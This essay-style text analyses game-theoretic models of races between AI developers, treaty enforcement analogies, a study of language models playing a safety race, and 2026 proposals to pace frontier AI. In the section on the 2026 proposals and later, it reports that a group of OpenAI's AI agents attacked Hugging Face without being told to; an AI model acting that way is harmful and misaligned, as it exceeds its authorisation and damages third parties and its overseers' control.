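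Barrett instead proposes to split the climate problem into separate treaties and enforce each by whatever means suits it. He suggested in 2008 that a treaty modelled on Montreal could control hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), industrial greenhouse gases that Kyoto had covered together with carbon dioxide. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol amended it to include HFCs, and more than 160 of them had ratified the amendment by October 2024. UNEP estimates that compliance will avoid between 0.3 and 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The amendment does not cover carbon dioxide, but it achieves more on HFCs than Kyoto did.

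### What a technology treaty would need

A treaty on a dangerous technology could use the same mechanism if its members controlled something that outsiders wanted and could not easily get elsewhere, such as specialised components, access to a large market or the technology itself. The leading countries would have to be members, because a leader outside the treaty would need little from those inside and could supply other outsiders. A minimum participation clause should therefore set a threshold for members' share of the critical supply, much as the Montreal Protocol set one for their share of consumption.

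Members would also need to be able to tell who was complying. The ozone treaty limits the tonnage of named chemicals, which pass through factories and ports. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* stresses that the treaty's commitments are binding, measurable and tied to dates. A promise to develop software carefully has no obvious unit of measurement.

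The Montreal Protocol's negotiators planned to consider a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. Experts concluded that the ban was impracticable, and members never adopted it. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but a circuit board looks the same whichever solvent the factory used. Much of a technology's safety likewise depends on how its makers developed and tested it, which an importer cannot see in the finished product. A treaty on technology safety would therefore need inspectors where the technology is developed, or rules about physical inputs that members can count.

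Finally, members must be willing to bear the cost of the sanctions. The ban on CFC trade was easy to support because it protected members' own manufacturers from outside competition. A ban on selling advanced equipment to outsiders instead deprives members' own exporters of some customers. Those exporters will press for exemptions, and every exemption makes it easier to stay outside the agreement. Members could share the losses through a common fund, so that the country with the largest exports does not pay for most of the enforcement.

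As in the example of reactor crew training, the penalty would also have to outweigh any competitive lead that an outsider gained. This would be seriously difficult for a moratorium on advanced AI, where the lead could be military as well as commercial. The ozone treaty could also work for years with a few small states outside it, because ozone loss depends on total emissions. If one outsider can cause the disaster alone, as with a weakest-link good, a treaty makes no one safe until the last members have joined.

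## AI developers choosing between safe and fast development

If an AI developer spends six more months testing a system, a competitor may release a similar one in the meantime. The cautious developer then loses customers as well as money, a problem the nuclear utilities hardly had. Game theorists and economists who have modelled this choice reach different conclusions about whether competition makes developers more or less careful, mainly because they make different assumptions about who bears the harm and how much a developer gains by finishing first.

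### Why the usual incentives may be weaker for AI

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, wrote in 2019 that AI development is responsible if most people would tolerate the risk of harm and accept the evidence used to estimate it. Responsible development can require a company to collect better data, test for longer, postpone a release or abandon a profitable product. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to do these things, but each of these pressures may be weaker for AI.

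Customers cannot inspect a complex machine-learning model, just as airline passengers cannot inspect flight software, so they don't know which model is worth paying more for. It was also unclear in 2019 who would be liable when an autonomous system injured a member of the public. Users of facial recognition can invade people's privacy or suppress political speech, but a company that is neither regulated nor liable for this may find that safeguards don't repay their cost. Microsoft has therefore called for rules that would make every company invest in them.

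How much these weaknesses matter depends on the value of speed. The first company to market can patent its methods, hire scarce researchers and win customers who would find it hard to switch later. But a company that comes second can copy the leader's research and see how regulators respond. Askell and colleagues say they analyze the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they don't believe this is true, and warn that treating companies this way can lead them to act like it.

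"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" names five factors that make cooperation on safety more likely. Four correspond to the payoffs of a two-player game, and the fifth is trust.

| Factor | What it changes |
|---|---|
| **High trust** | Raises the chance a firm gives to the other's cooperation |
| **Shared upside** | Raises R, the payoff when both cooperate |
| **Low exposure** | Raises S, the payoff of cooperating alone |
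| **Low advantage** | Lowers T, the payoff of defecting alone |
| **Shared downside** | Lowers P, the payoff when both defect |

In an assurance game, a firm does better to cooperate if the chance it gives to the other's cooperation is above

(P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With the payoffs used earlier (R = 32, T = 28, P = 20 and S = 18), cooperating gives a developer a higher expected payoff if the chance that the other developer cooperates is above one in three. Raising S to 19 reduces a lone cooperator's loss and lowers this threshold to one in five, as does cutting T to 24.

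Askell and colleagues suggest four ways for companies and others to make cooperation more likely: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the work to outside oversight, and rewarding those who keep to safety standards. Oversight mostly builds trust, which is not enough in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation there requires changing the payoffs, as rewards for meeting standards do.

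### Skill, hostility and information

In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman presented an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a skill k, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety x between 0 and 1. The team with the highest k − x finishes first, and its system is safe with probability x. If the system is unsafe, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, or how much they mind losing to one another.

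Suppose two teams know each other's skill and one leads by d. To overtake a leader with safety x, the follower has to accept a safety level below x − d, so that is the most it can expect to gain. By staying behind it expects (1 − e)x. It therefore stays behind if

(1 − e)x ≥ x − d, or x ≤ d/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the follower from overtaking. This level is d/e, where d is the lead and e is the enmity between the teams, or 1 if d is greater than e. Disaster is therefore most likely when the lead is small and enmity is high. With a lead of 0.3 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, it accepts a 40 per cent chance.

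Now suppose that neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and that both choose the same x, so each wins half the time. If one team adds a small amount of safety z, its payoff rises by z in the half of cases it wins, but with probability z/μ the change turns a win into a loss, which lowers its payoff by ex. The two effects balance when x = μ/(2e). If each team knows only its own skill, the equilibrium is x = k/(1 + e). As before, x cannot exceed 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster for two teams with e = 1.

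| Range of skill, μ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own skill | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **4** | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Risk decreases down each column because cutting safety is less likely to decide the race when skill varies more. It increases from the first column to the last because a team that knows the race is close also knows that a small cut in safety could win it. A team that doesn't know how close the race is has to allow for the chance that it is far ahead or far behind, in which case the cut would only add danger.

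Armstrong and his colleagues conclude that information, enmity and extra teams all raise the risk of disaster. With μ = 2 and no information, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33 per cent. But teams that know their rival's skill as well as their own are sometimes safer than teams that know only their own. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own skill and 42 per cent when each also knows its rival's, because the leader can then see that it is far enough ahead to take more care.

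These results concern what teams know about one another's progress. Inspectors' reports on whether a rival is keeping its safety promises are a different kind of information, and nothing in the model is a reason to withhold them.

### A race that rewards the fastest

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models AI development as a race between pairs of teams. Teams tend to copy strategies that have earned more, and occasionally try one at random, instead of calculating their best move. A safe team pays a cost each round and needs W rounds to finish. An unsafe team avoids the cost and moves s times as fast, but with probability p it loses everything it has earned. The first to finish wins a prize B, and teams that finish together share it. Teams also earn some income from the market each round, but this income and the cost of safety hardly matter when the prize is large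 and only a few rounds away.

Payoffs in the model are per round. Two safe teams each win half the prize over W rounds, or B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe teams need only W/s rounds but may lose everything, so each earns s(1 − p) times as much. An unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize unless it fails, and the safe team gets nothing. A team's payoffs, in units of B/(2W), are as follows.

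| | Other team is safe | Other team is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team is safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Team is unsafe** | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

The teams are better off if all are safe than if all are unsafe when

1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s.

Imitation follows a different rule. When half the population is safe and half unsafe, a safe team earns 1/2 on average and an unsafe one earns 3s(1 − p)/2. In a large population, the strategy that earns more in this even mixture is the likelier of the two to take over. Safety therefore spreads only if

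1 > 3s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, teams would do better if all of them developed safely, but imitation leads most to cut corners. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. They call the range below it the innovation zone. They call the range above it the compliance zone, because teams there become safe without regulation.

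The dilemma zone contains two games. At p = 0.6, an unsafe team earns 1.2 against a safe one and 0.6 against another unsafe one, so the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At p = 0.7, these payoffs fall to 0.9 and 0.45. A team then prefers to be safe if its rival is, which makes the race an assurance game, but by Askell's condition it would have to be 82 per cent sure that its rival will be safe. The race changes from one game to the other at p = 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67. Below that risk, a regulator has to change the payoffs, while above it, credible inspections might be enough.

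Retaliation, which can sustain cooperation in a repeated game, has little effect here. Han and colleagues add a conditional strategy that is safe in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. Against an unsafe rival, a conditional team falls behind in the first round and never catches up, so it loses the prize. Adding the strategy does not change either threshold.

More competitors make the problem worse, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, and one is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. With N teams, the lower threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, but the 3 in the upper threshold becomes N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). For five teams and s = 1.5, the upper threshold is 0.94.

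### Whether enforced safety can lower welfare

In the innovation zone, teams in the model earn more when both cut corners than when both develop safely. At p = 0.2 and s = 1.5, two unsafe teams earn 1.2 each and two safe teams earn 1 each, so a rule that made both safe would reduce their earnings by 17 per cent. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should not reverse unsafe behaviour in this zone because doing so would lower social welfare. This conclusion depends on the value assigned to speed in the model and on whose welfare is included.

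Because payoffs are per round, a team that wins in two thirds of the time earns 1.5 times as much per round from the same prize. This makes sense if the team can immediately start another, equally valuable race. If there is only one prize, finishing sooner is worth much less. Suppose unsafe teams finish in two years and safe teams in three, and a year's delay divides the prize's value by 1.1. It is better for all teams to be safe whenever the risk p is above 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. If delay doesn't reduce the prize's value, safety is better at any risk above zero.

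Han and colleagues also measure social welfare as the average payoff of the teams in the race. They test a version in which an unsafe team's disaster destroys some or all of its rival's earnings too. They find that this moves neither threshold when the prize is near, because a safe team that loses to an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has little else to lose. The test doesn't include harm to anyone outside the race.

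Harm to outsiders is easy to add. Suppose that when both teams are unsafe, a disaster happens with probability p and costs the public h times the value of the prize. Per round, and relative to two safe teams, two unsafe teams then produce s(1 − p) − sph. Safety is better for everyone together when this is below 1, which means

p > (1 − 1/s) / (1 + h).

| Harm to outsiders, as a multiple of the prize | Risk above which safety is better overall (s = 1.5) |
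|---|---|
| **0** | 33% |
| **1** | 17% |
| **9** | 3.3% |
| **99** | 0.33% |

The upper threshold stays at 78 per cent because the teams do not count harm to others when deciding whom to imitate. With h = 9, the dilemma therefore runs from 3.3 to 78 per cent, and most of the innovation zone disappears.

The public may also benefit from getting the technology sooner. If a success gives the public g times the prize, the threshold becomes (1 − 1/s) × (1 + g) / (1 + g + h). With g and h both 9, it is 18 per cent. Haste can therefore be worth some range of risk even to outsiders, but a regulator can find that range only by comparing the harm with the total benefit. If the harm from a disaster were a hundred times the total benefit, the range would end at a third of one per cent.

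Liability would bring the teams' own choices closer to this standard. If unsafe teams had to pay the full h, dividing the damages as they divide the prize, the upper threshold would also fall by a factor of 1 + h, to 7.8 per cent when h = 9. Imitation would still favour unsafe teams between 3.3 and 7.8 per cent. Liability would have much less effect on a company that couldn't pay such damages.

Han and colleagues find the opposite problem, too much caution, when the prize is so distant that market income matters more. In their example, two teams share an income of 4 per round, and safety costs each of them 1, or half its share. If nobody detects unsafe work, teams earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe, up to a disaster risk of 50 per cent. However, the conditional strategy beats the unsafe one from a risk of 25 per cent. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should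 sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races, but their formula leaves out the risk that conditional teams take when they copy an unsafe rival. If conditional teams faced the same risk as the rival, both thresholds would be 50 per cent and there would be no excess caution. Han and colleagues also get a 50 per cent threshold for the conditional strategy when an unsafe team's disaster destroys all of its rival's earnings.

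### Punishment, rewards and voluntary commitments

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe teams that can slow down an unsafe rival, though doing so also slows the safe teams. A company might do this by reporting a competitor's misconduct or refusing to work with that competitor. Safe teams can instead help a safe rival go faster, for instance by sharing staff and knowledge.

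Punishment can work in this race even when it hurts the punisher as much as the target. If a punisher halts both itself and the unsafe team, neither wins the prize, so the unsafe team loses its advantage over the safe one. Which strategy does better then depends on what teams earn against their own kind, which is 1 each for two safe teams and s(1 − p) each for two unsafe ones. Punishers therefore beat unsafe teams whenever p is above 1 − 1/s, which covers the whole dilemma zone. In ordinary social dilemmas, according to Han and colleagues, punishment promotes cooperation only if it hurts the target much more than the punisher.

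When punishment is severe and burdens the punisher little, it also suppresses unsafe teams in the innovation zone, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. This leaves the racers worse off, but whether it leaves society worse off depends on the harm to outsiders. In their model, only safe teams can slow others down, and only in response to unsafe behaviour. They acknowledge that companies might slow rivals for worse reasons, such as launching a cyberattack to gain a lead. Laboratory groups with a lot of antisocial punishment show how much such behaviour could matter.

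Rewards do not cause over-regulation in the model, but they need to be very efficient. If giving a reward slows a team by 1.5 units and speeds up its rival by 3, two teams that reward each other both move at 2.5 times the normal safe speed. They beat unsafe teams when 2.5 > 3s(1 − p). For s = 1.5, this requires a risk above 44 per cent, compared with 78 per cent without rewards. At a risk of 75 per cent, this reward reduces unsafe behaviour more than punishment with the same numbers. A reward that takes as much speed from the giver as it adds to the recipient achieves nothing.

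However, rewarding teams never become common. Safe teams that accept rewards without giving any earn more, which is another case of second-order free riding. Unsafe teams can then spread again at the expense of these safe teams, until rewarding teams return. This cycle keeps unsafe behaviour common in the innovation zone, where it is the preferred outcome in the model. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and strong penalties when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. But if a failure could greatly harm outsiders, not knowing the risk is also a reason for penalties.

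A third approach lets teams choose whether the rules apply to them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams that can agree beforehand to be safe. The agreement holds only if both accept it. If a team breaks it, its partner or an outside institution can slow that team down, but a team that never agreed faces no penalty.

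In much of the dilemma zone, the successful strategy is to offer the agreement, keep it if the rival signs, punish a breach, and be unsafe if the rival refuses. A team that offers to sign no longer risks being the only safe one. At p = 0.6, two teams earn 1 each if they keep the agreement and 0.6 each if either refuses, because both are then unsafe. At p = 0.2, they earn 1 each by signing and 1.2 each by refusing, so they refuse and over-regulation doesn't arise. When the risk is very high, teams are safe without any agreement.

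Safety agreements depend on catching and punishing teams that break them. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the target, some teams sign and then cut corners on safety. Punishment by an institution gives similar results, although weaker penalties leave more unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone.

The teams also sign only when safety benefits them. At a risk of 20 per cent with h = 9, both would refuse, even though the public would be much better off if both developed safely. All these agreements are between two teams. In a larger race, one company that refuses can win the prize while the signatories keep their promises, unless the agreement releases them, as a treaty with a minimum participation clause would. Han and colleagues leave agreements among many teams for future work.

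### Language models and people in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play a version of this race and compared them with people who had played it in an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han. In each round, two players simultaneously choose between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5. The unsafe step also pays more immediately, 2.4 rather than 1.0 if the rival is safe and 2.0 rather than 0.6 if the rival is unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race has a 0.2 probability of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end wins 100, and tied players split it. The winner then loses everything with a probability equal to the maximum risk for that race multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe. A player who finishes behind does not face this risk.

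For players who make the same choice in every round, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| **60%** | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| **90%** | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At 10 per cent risk, being unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones, so these two strategies pose no dilemma. At 60 and 90 per cent they form an assurance game. An evolutionary model that also includes conditional strategies predicts that players will be unsafe 99 per cent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 per cent at the middle one and 2 per cent at the highest. People did not follow this pattern. In a comparison planned in advance, Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the two higher risk levels.

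The comparison covered 340 people and seven language models, with 60 sequences of play from each model. Over the first five rounds, they chose the unsafe step at very different rates.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano (OpenAI)** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic)** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic)** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI)** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Three Gemini models (Google)** | 73% to 83% |

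GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but played differently from people. A program that grouped similar sequences found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into two. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of what people did next. Among the models, the best predictor varied between the rival's move, the gap between the players and the level of risk.

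It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. In another test, showing a model the immediate consequences of each choice raised its share of unsafe choices from 52 to 61 per cent, although the game had not changed. The seven models might do much better on the same questions, but their choices alone can't show whether they were weighing risks or reacting to the wording.

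In races with three to five models, unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano played unsafely 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the prompt gave its company's executive a strong taste for risk, it played unsafely more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues treat these as exploratory findings about particular models and prompts.

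The study provides very little evidence about how companies would behave. Neither the people nor the AI models answered to shareholders, had years to find out what their rivals were doing, or could have injured anyone. Claude's low rate of unsafe choices and Gemini's high rate are not evidence of how careful Anthropic or Google would be in a race. The human results do suggest, however, that behaviour may not change as sharply with risk as the thresholds in the evolutionary models imply.

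### Safety spending in a supply chain

Tsoy models a supply chain where nobody wins by finishing first, and competing firms build on one provider's language model and bear the cost of its errors. Each firm wants a certain total amount of safety training and adds whatever the provider has not supplied, so it adds correspondingly less if the provider does more.

As long as the firms still buy some safety training of their own, underinvestment by the provider makes safety more expensive but doesn't make the final products less safe. The expense rises because each firm pays separately for work that the provider could have done once. The shortfall can be large. Suppose the firms pay by subscription, the provider's bargaining power lets it keep half of the gains from its model, and the useful effect of its training grows with the square root of the amount. The provider then does only a quarter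 of the safety training that would maximise the industry's profit.

With enough firms, the provider sells the same safety work so many times that it may supply all the safety training they want. The firms then stop buying their own, so any shortfall by the provider reaches the final products. Whether the provider falls short depends on how strongly the firms compete. By Tsoy's formulas, if five firms sell moderately similar services, a firm that becomes safer gains 2.3 times as much as the industry does, because the rest of its gain comes at its rivals' expense. A provider paid by subscription can charge for some of what firms gain at each other's expense. It invests less than the industry would want if it keeps under 43 per cent of the firms' gains from safety, and more if it keeps a larger share.

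Tsoy calls the shortfall a collective action problem, because the firms would all gain by paying the provider to do more but each bargains with it separately. A regulator could require a minimum level of safety from the provider, or subsidise its safety work and tax the industry to cover part of the cost. In Tsoy's model, moving liability for accidents from the firms to the provider would not change anyone's investment, because the provider would raise its fees to match. New liability for harm that neither the firms nor the provider had paid for would usually increase investment, unless much of the cost was unavoidable however well they trained the AI model.

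Competition therefore discourages care in Han's race, where a careful team loses the prize to a careless one, and encourages it in Tsoy's market, where a careful firm has lower costs than a careless one and takes some of its business. The same AI developer can be in both situations. It may work hard to stop its chatbot giving bad advice, because customers notice and leave, while rushing the tests for rarer and larger dangers that would mostly harm other people. A good record on everyday errors is therefore weak evidence of how a developer handles catastrophic risks.

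## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI development together

In 2026, several companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, began to say that development might have to slow down, but that none of them could slow down alone. Game theorists call this problem a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two economic models from that autumn differ on whether a voluntary slowdown could last, mainly because only one of them lets a company respond when a rival speeds up.

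### From pledges to an accord

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company with a long lead can pause and still be first, so Anthropic was now committed to pausing only when doing so would least harm its competitive position.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it asks the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for a stop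 or a pause. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI progress "at some point in the future", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

By September, Amodei wanted companies to immediately slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on the risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI systems had started to help build their successors, and a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. The Indian Express sets out his plan in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

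1. Each company gives independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

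Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that, meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and xAI had raised $20 billion to expand.

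President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. The White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

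In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the signatories agreed on dates for the Accord. The companies were to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by that date. None of these steps limits how fast a company develops AI.

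### Who objects to a slowdown

Some critics distrust the companies that are asking for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is causing a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic is winning that race, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself. The nuclear utilities policed one another with some success, but alongside a regulator that could close a plant.

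Others expect regulation to protect the leading companies. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites two such critics, the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz. Their concern is reasonable, because a limit on speed can also stop a newcomer from catching up.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is asking for too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he criticises Anthropic's "race to the top", a strategy of setting an example of safe development for competitors to copy. As part of this strategy, Anthropic also races towards more powerful AI, which encourages competitors to race too. He considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low to justify this, and adds that a company could set an example from second place.

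Governments also resisted. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei had said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

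### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety, which includes both technical research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The firms face a risk of disaster only while the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety. The hazard rate, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, can rise as this gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

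At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at the smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both pace, advancing exactly as fast as safety does, each firm's profit grows at g(α − β). Pacing therefore reduces each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β), and both firms are better off pacing if the hazard from racing exceeds this reduction.

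A firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down faces a different choice, because slowing to the speed of safety lets it avoid the risk until the rival catches up. The firm gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth, while the rival's progress hurts it just as much as before. It therefore gains by slowing down if the hazard is above (1 − g)α.

These two cutoffs divide the game into three regimes. Because the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing worth the same to the firms. Their main example has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

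| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not |
| **Between the cutoffs** | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| **Above (1 − g)α** | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not |

At an effective hazard of 0.9, both racing and pacing are equilibria. With the example's discount rate of 3, two equally advanced firms at the safety threshold each get 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 per unit of initial profit if both pace, and 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345 if both race. Both firms prefer the pacing equilibrium, but neither can bring it about alone.

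Suppose one firm is at the threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and the other is at 0.10. If the leader slows down and the follower catches up and then joins it in pacing, the leader gets 0.370. If the follower keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again, the leader gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing throughout. The leader should slow down if it thinks the chance that the follower will join is more than about 17 per cent. This is an assurance game, and a fairly easy one for the leader because it can resume racing if the follower does not join.

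The threat of renewed racing can sustain the agreement. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, the firms can use grim trigger, which means pacing until either one speeds up and then racing forever. A firm that speeds up gets 0.345 instead of 0.40 because its rival reacts at once, whereas a defector in the repeated public goods game gets a profitable round first. The threat is credible because a firm that expects its rival to race does best to race too.

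However, an agreement can come too late. With the same constant hazard, two equally advanced firms that are already ahead of safety would pause for at most 0.12 units of time to let safety catch up. If safety needed longer, both would keep racing, because pausing would mean losing too much growth while still facing the danger.

The example also shows how much danger profit-seeking firms will accept. The model's unit of time is arbitrary, and its length in years depends on how fast profits grow. If racing for a year multiplied a firm's profit by about seven while its rival stood still, one unit would be a year, and a hazard of 0.9 would mean a 59 per cent chance of disaster in that year. If racing for a year raised profit by only about 22 per cent, one unit would be ten years, and the chance would be about 9 per cent a year. At hazards below the lower cutoff, a little over half of 0.9, the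 firms would not pace at all. The public would want them to pace at much lower risks, since in the model the firms lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also bore society's losses.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs would fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and unconditional racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a constant hazard of 0.9. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with the distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as the firms can advance.

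### What a hidden lead is worth

AI companies often use models internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice at once that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it, when the rival first sees it. A company that races in secret during the lag builds a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap because both have the same top speed. A longer lag therefore weakens the threat of renewed racing.

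By their formula, the longest lag at which pacing can survive in the example, with a constant hazard above the threshold, is as follows.

| Hazard | Longest lag, in units of time |
|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0 |
| **0.6** | 0.09 |
| **0.7** | 0.20 |
| **0.8** | 0.35 |
| **0.9** | 0.61 |
| **1 or more** | No limit |

If one unit is ten years, these limits run from about eleven months at a hazard of 0.6 to six years at 0.9, and a few months of secrecy would seldom matter. If one unit is a year, they run from about a month to seven months, and a single hidden training run could undermine the agreement. More patient firms could tolerate longer lags. Transparency makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

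Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress. This would work only if the evaluators told rivals, or a body that rivals trust, how capable the internal models are. Amodei's evaluators would mainly check safety practices and report incidents, which wouldn't necessarily reveal those capabilities. Musk's idea of withholding new capabilities while research continues would lengthen the lag. It would make the public safer from misuse of released models but give rivals more reason to suspect one another.

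Armstrong and his colleagues found that knowing more about rivals' progress can increase risk, but the teams in their model cannot punish a rival that speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms use this information to respond. Their version with a lag assumes that an internal AI model is harmless until the company deploys it, but the Hugging Face attack, which involved an internal OpenAI model, suggests otherwise. Evaluators may therefore be even more useful for catching dangerous behaviour than for building trust between firms.

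### The contest for the prize and the shared hazard

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates two reasons for companies to develop AI too fast. The first is competition for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. The second is that each lab bears only part of the hazard it creates. His model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the stakes of all three.

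A lab that takes one month longer loses 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff because it is paid later and another 2.5 per cent because it is less likely to win the prize. The lab is responsible for only a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay reduces that hazard by only a third as much as a month's delay by all three labs would. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would lower the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) by at least 3 × 0.0275 = 0.0825.

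Under a rule that binds every lab, all the labs arrive together, so delay doesn't lower any lab's chance of winning, and the whole hazard is included in the calculation. The labs then gain from another month of delay as long as it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025.

| | Hazard reduction needed to justify a month's delay | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
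|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 0.0825 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Contest only: each lab counts all the hazard it adds** | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **Shared hazard only: speed does not affect who wins** | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

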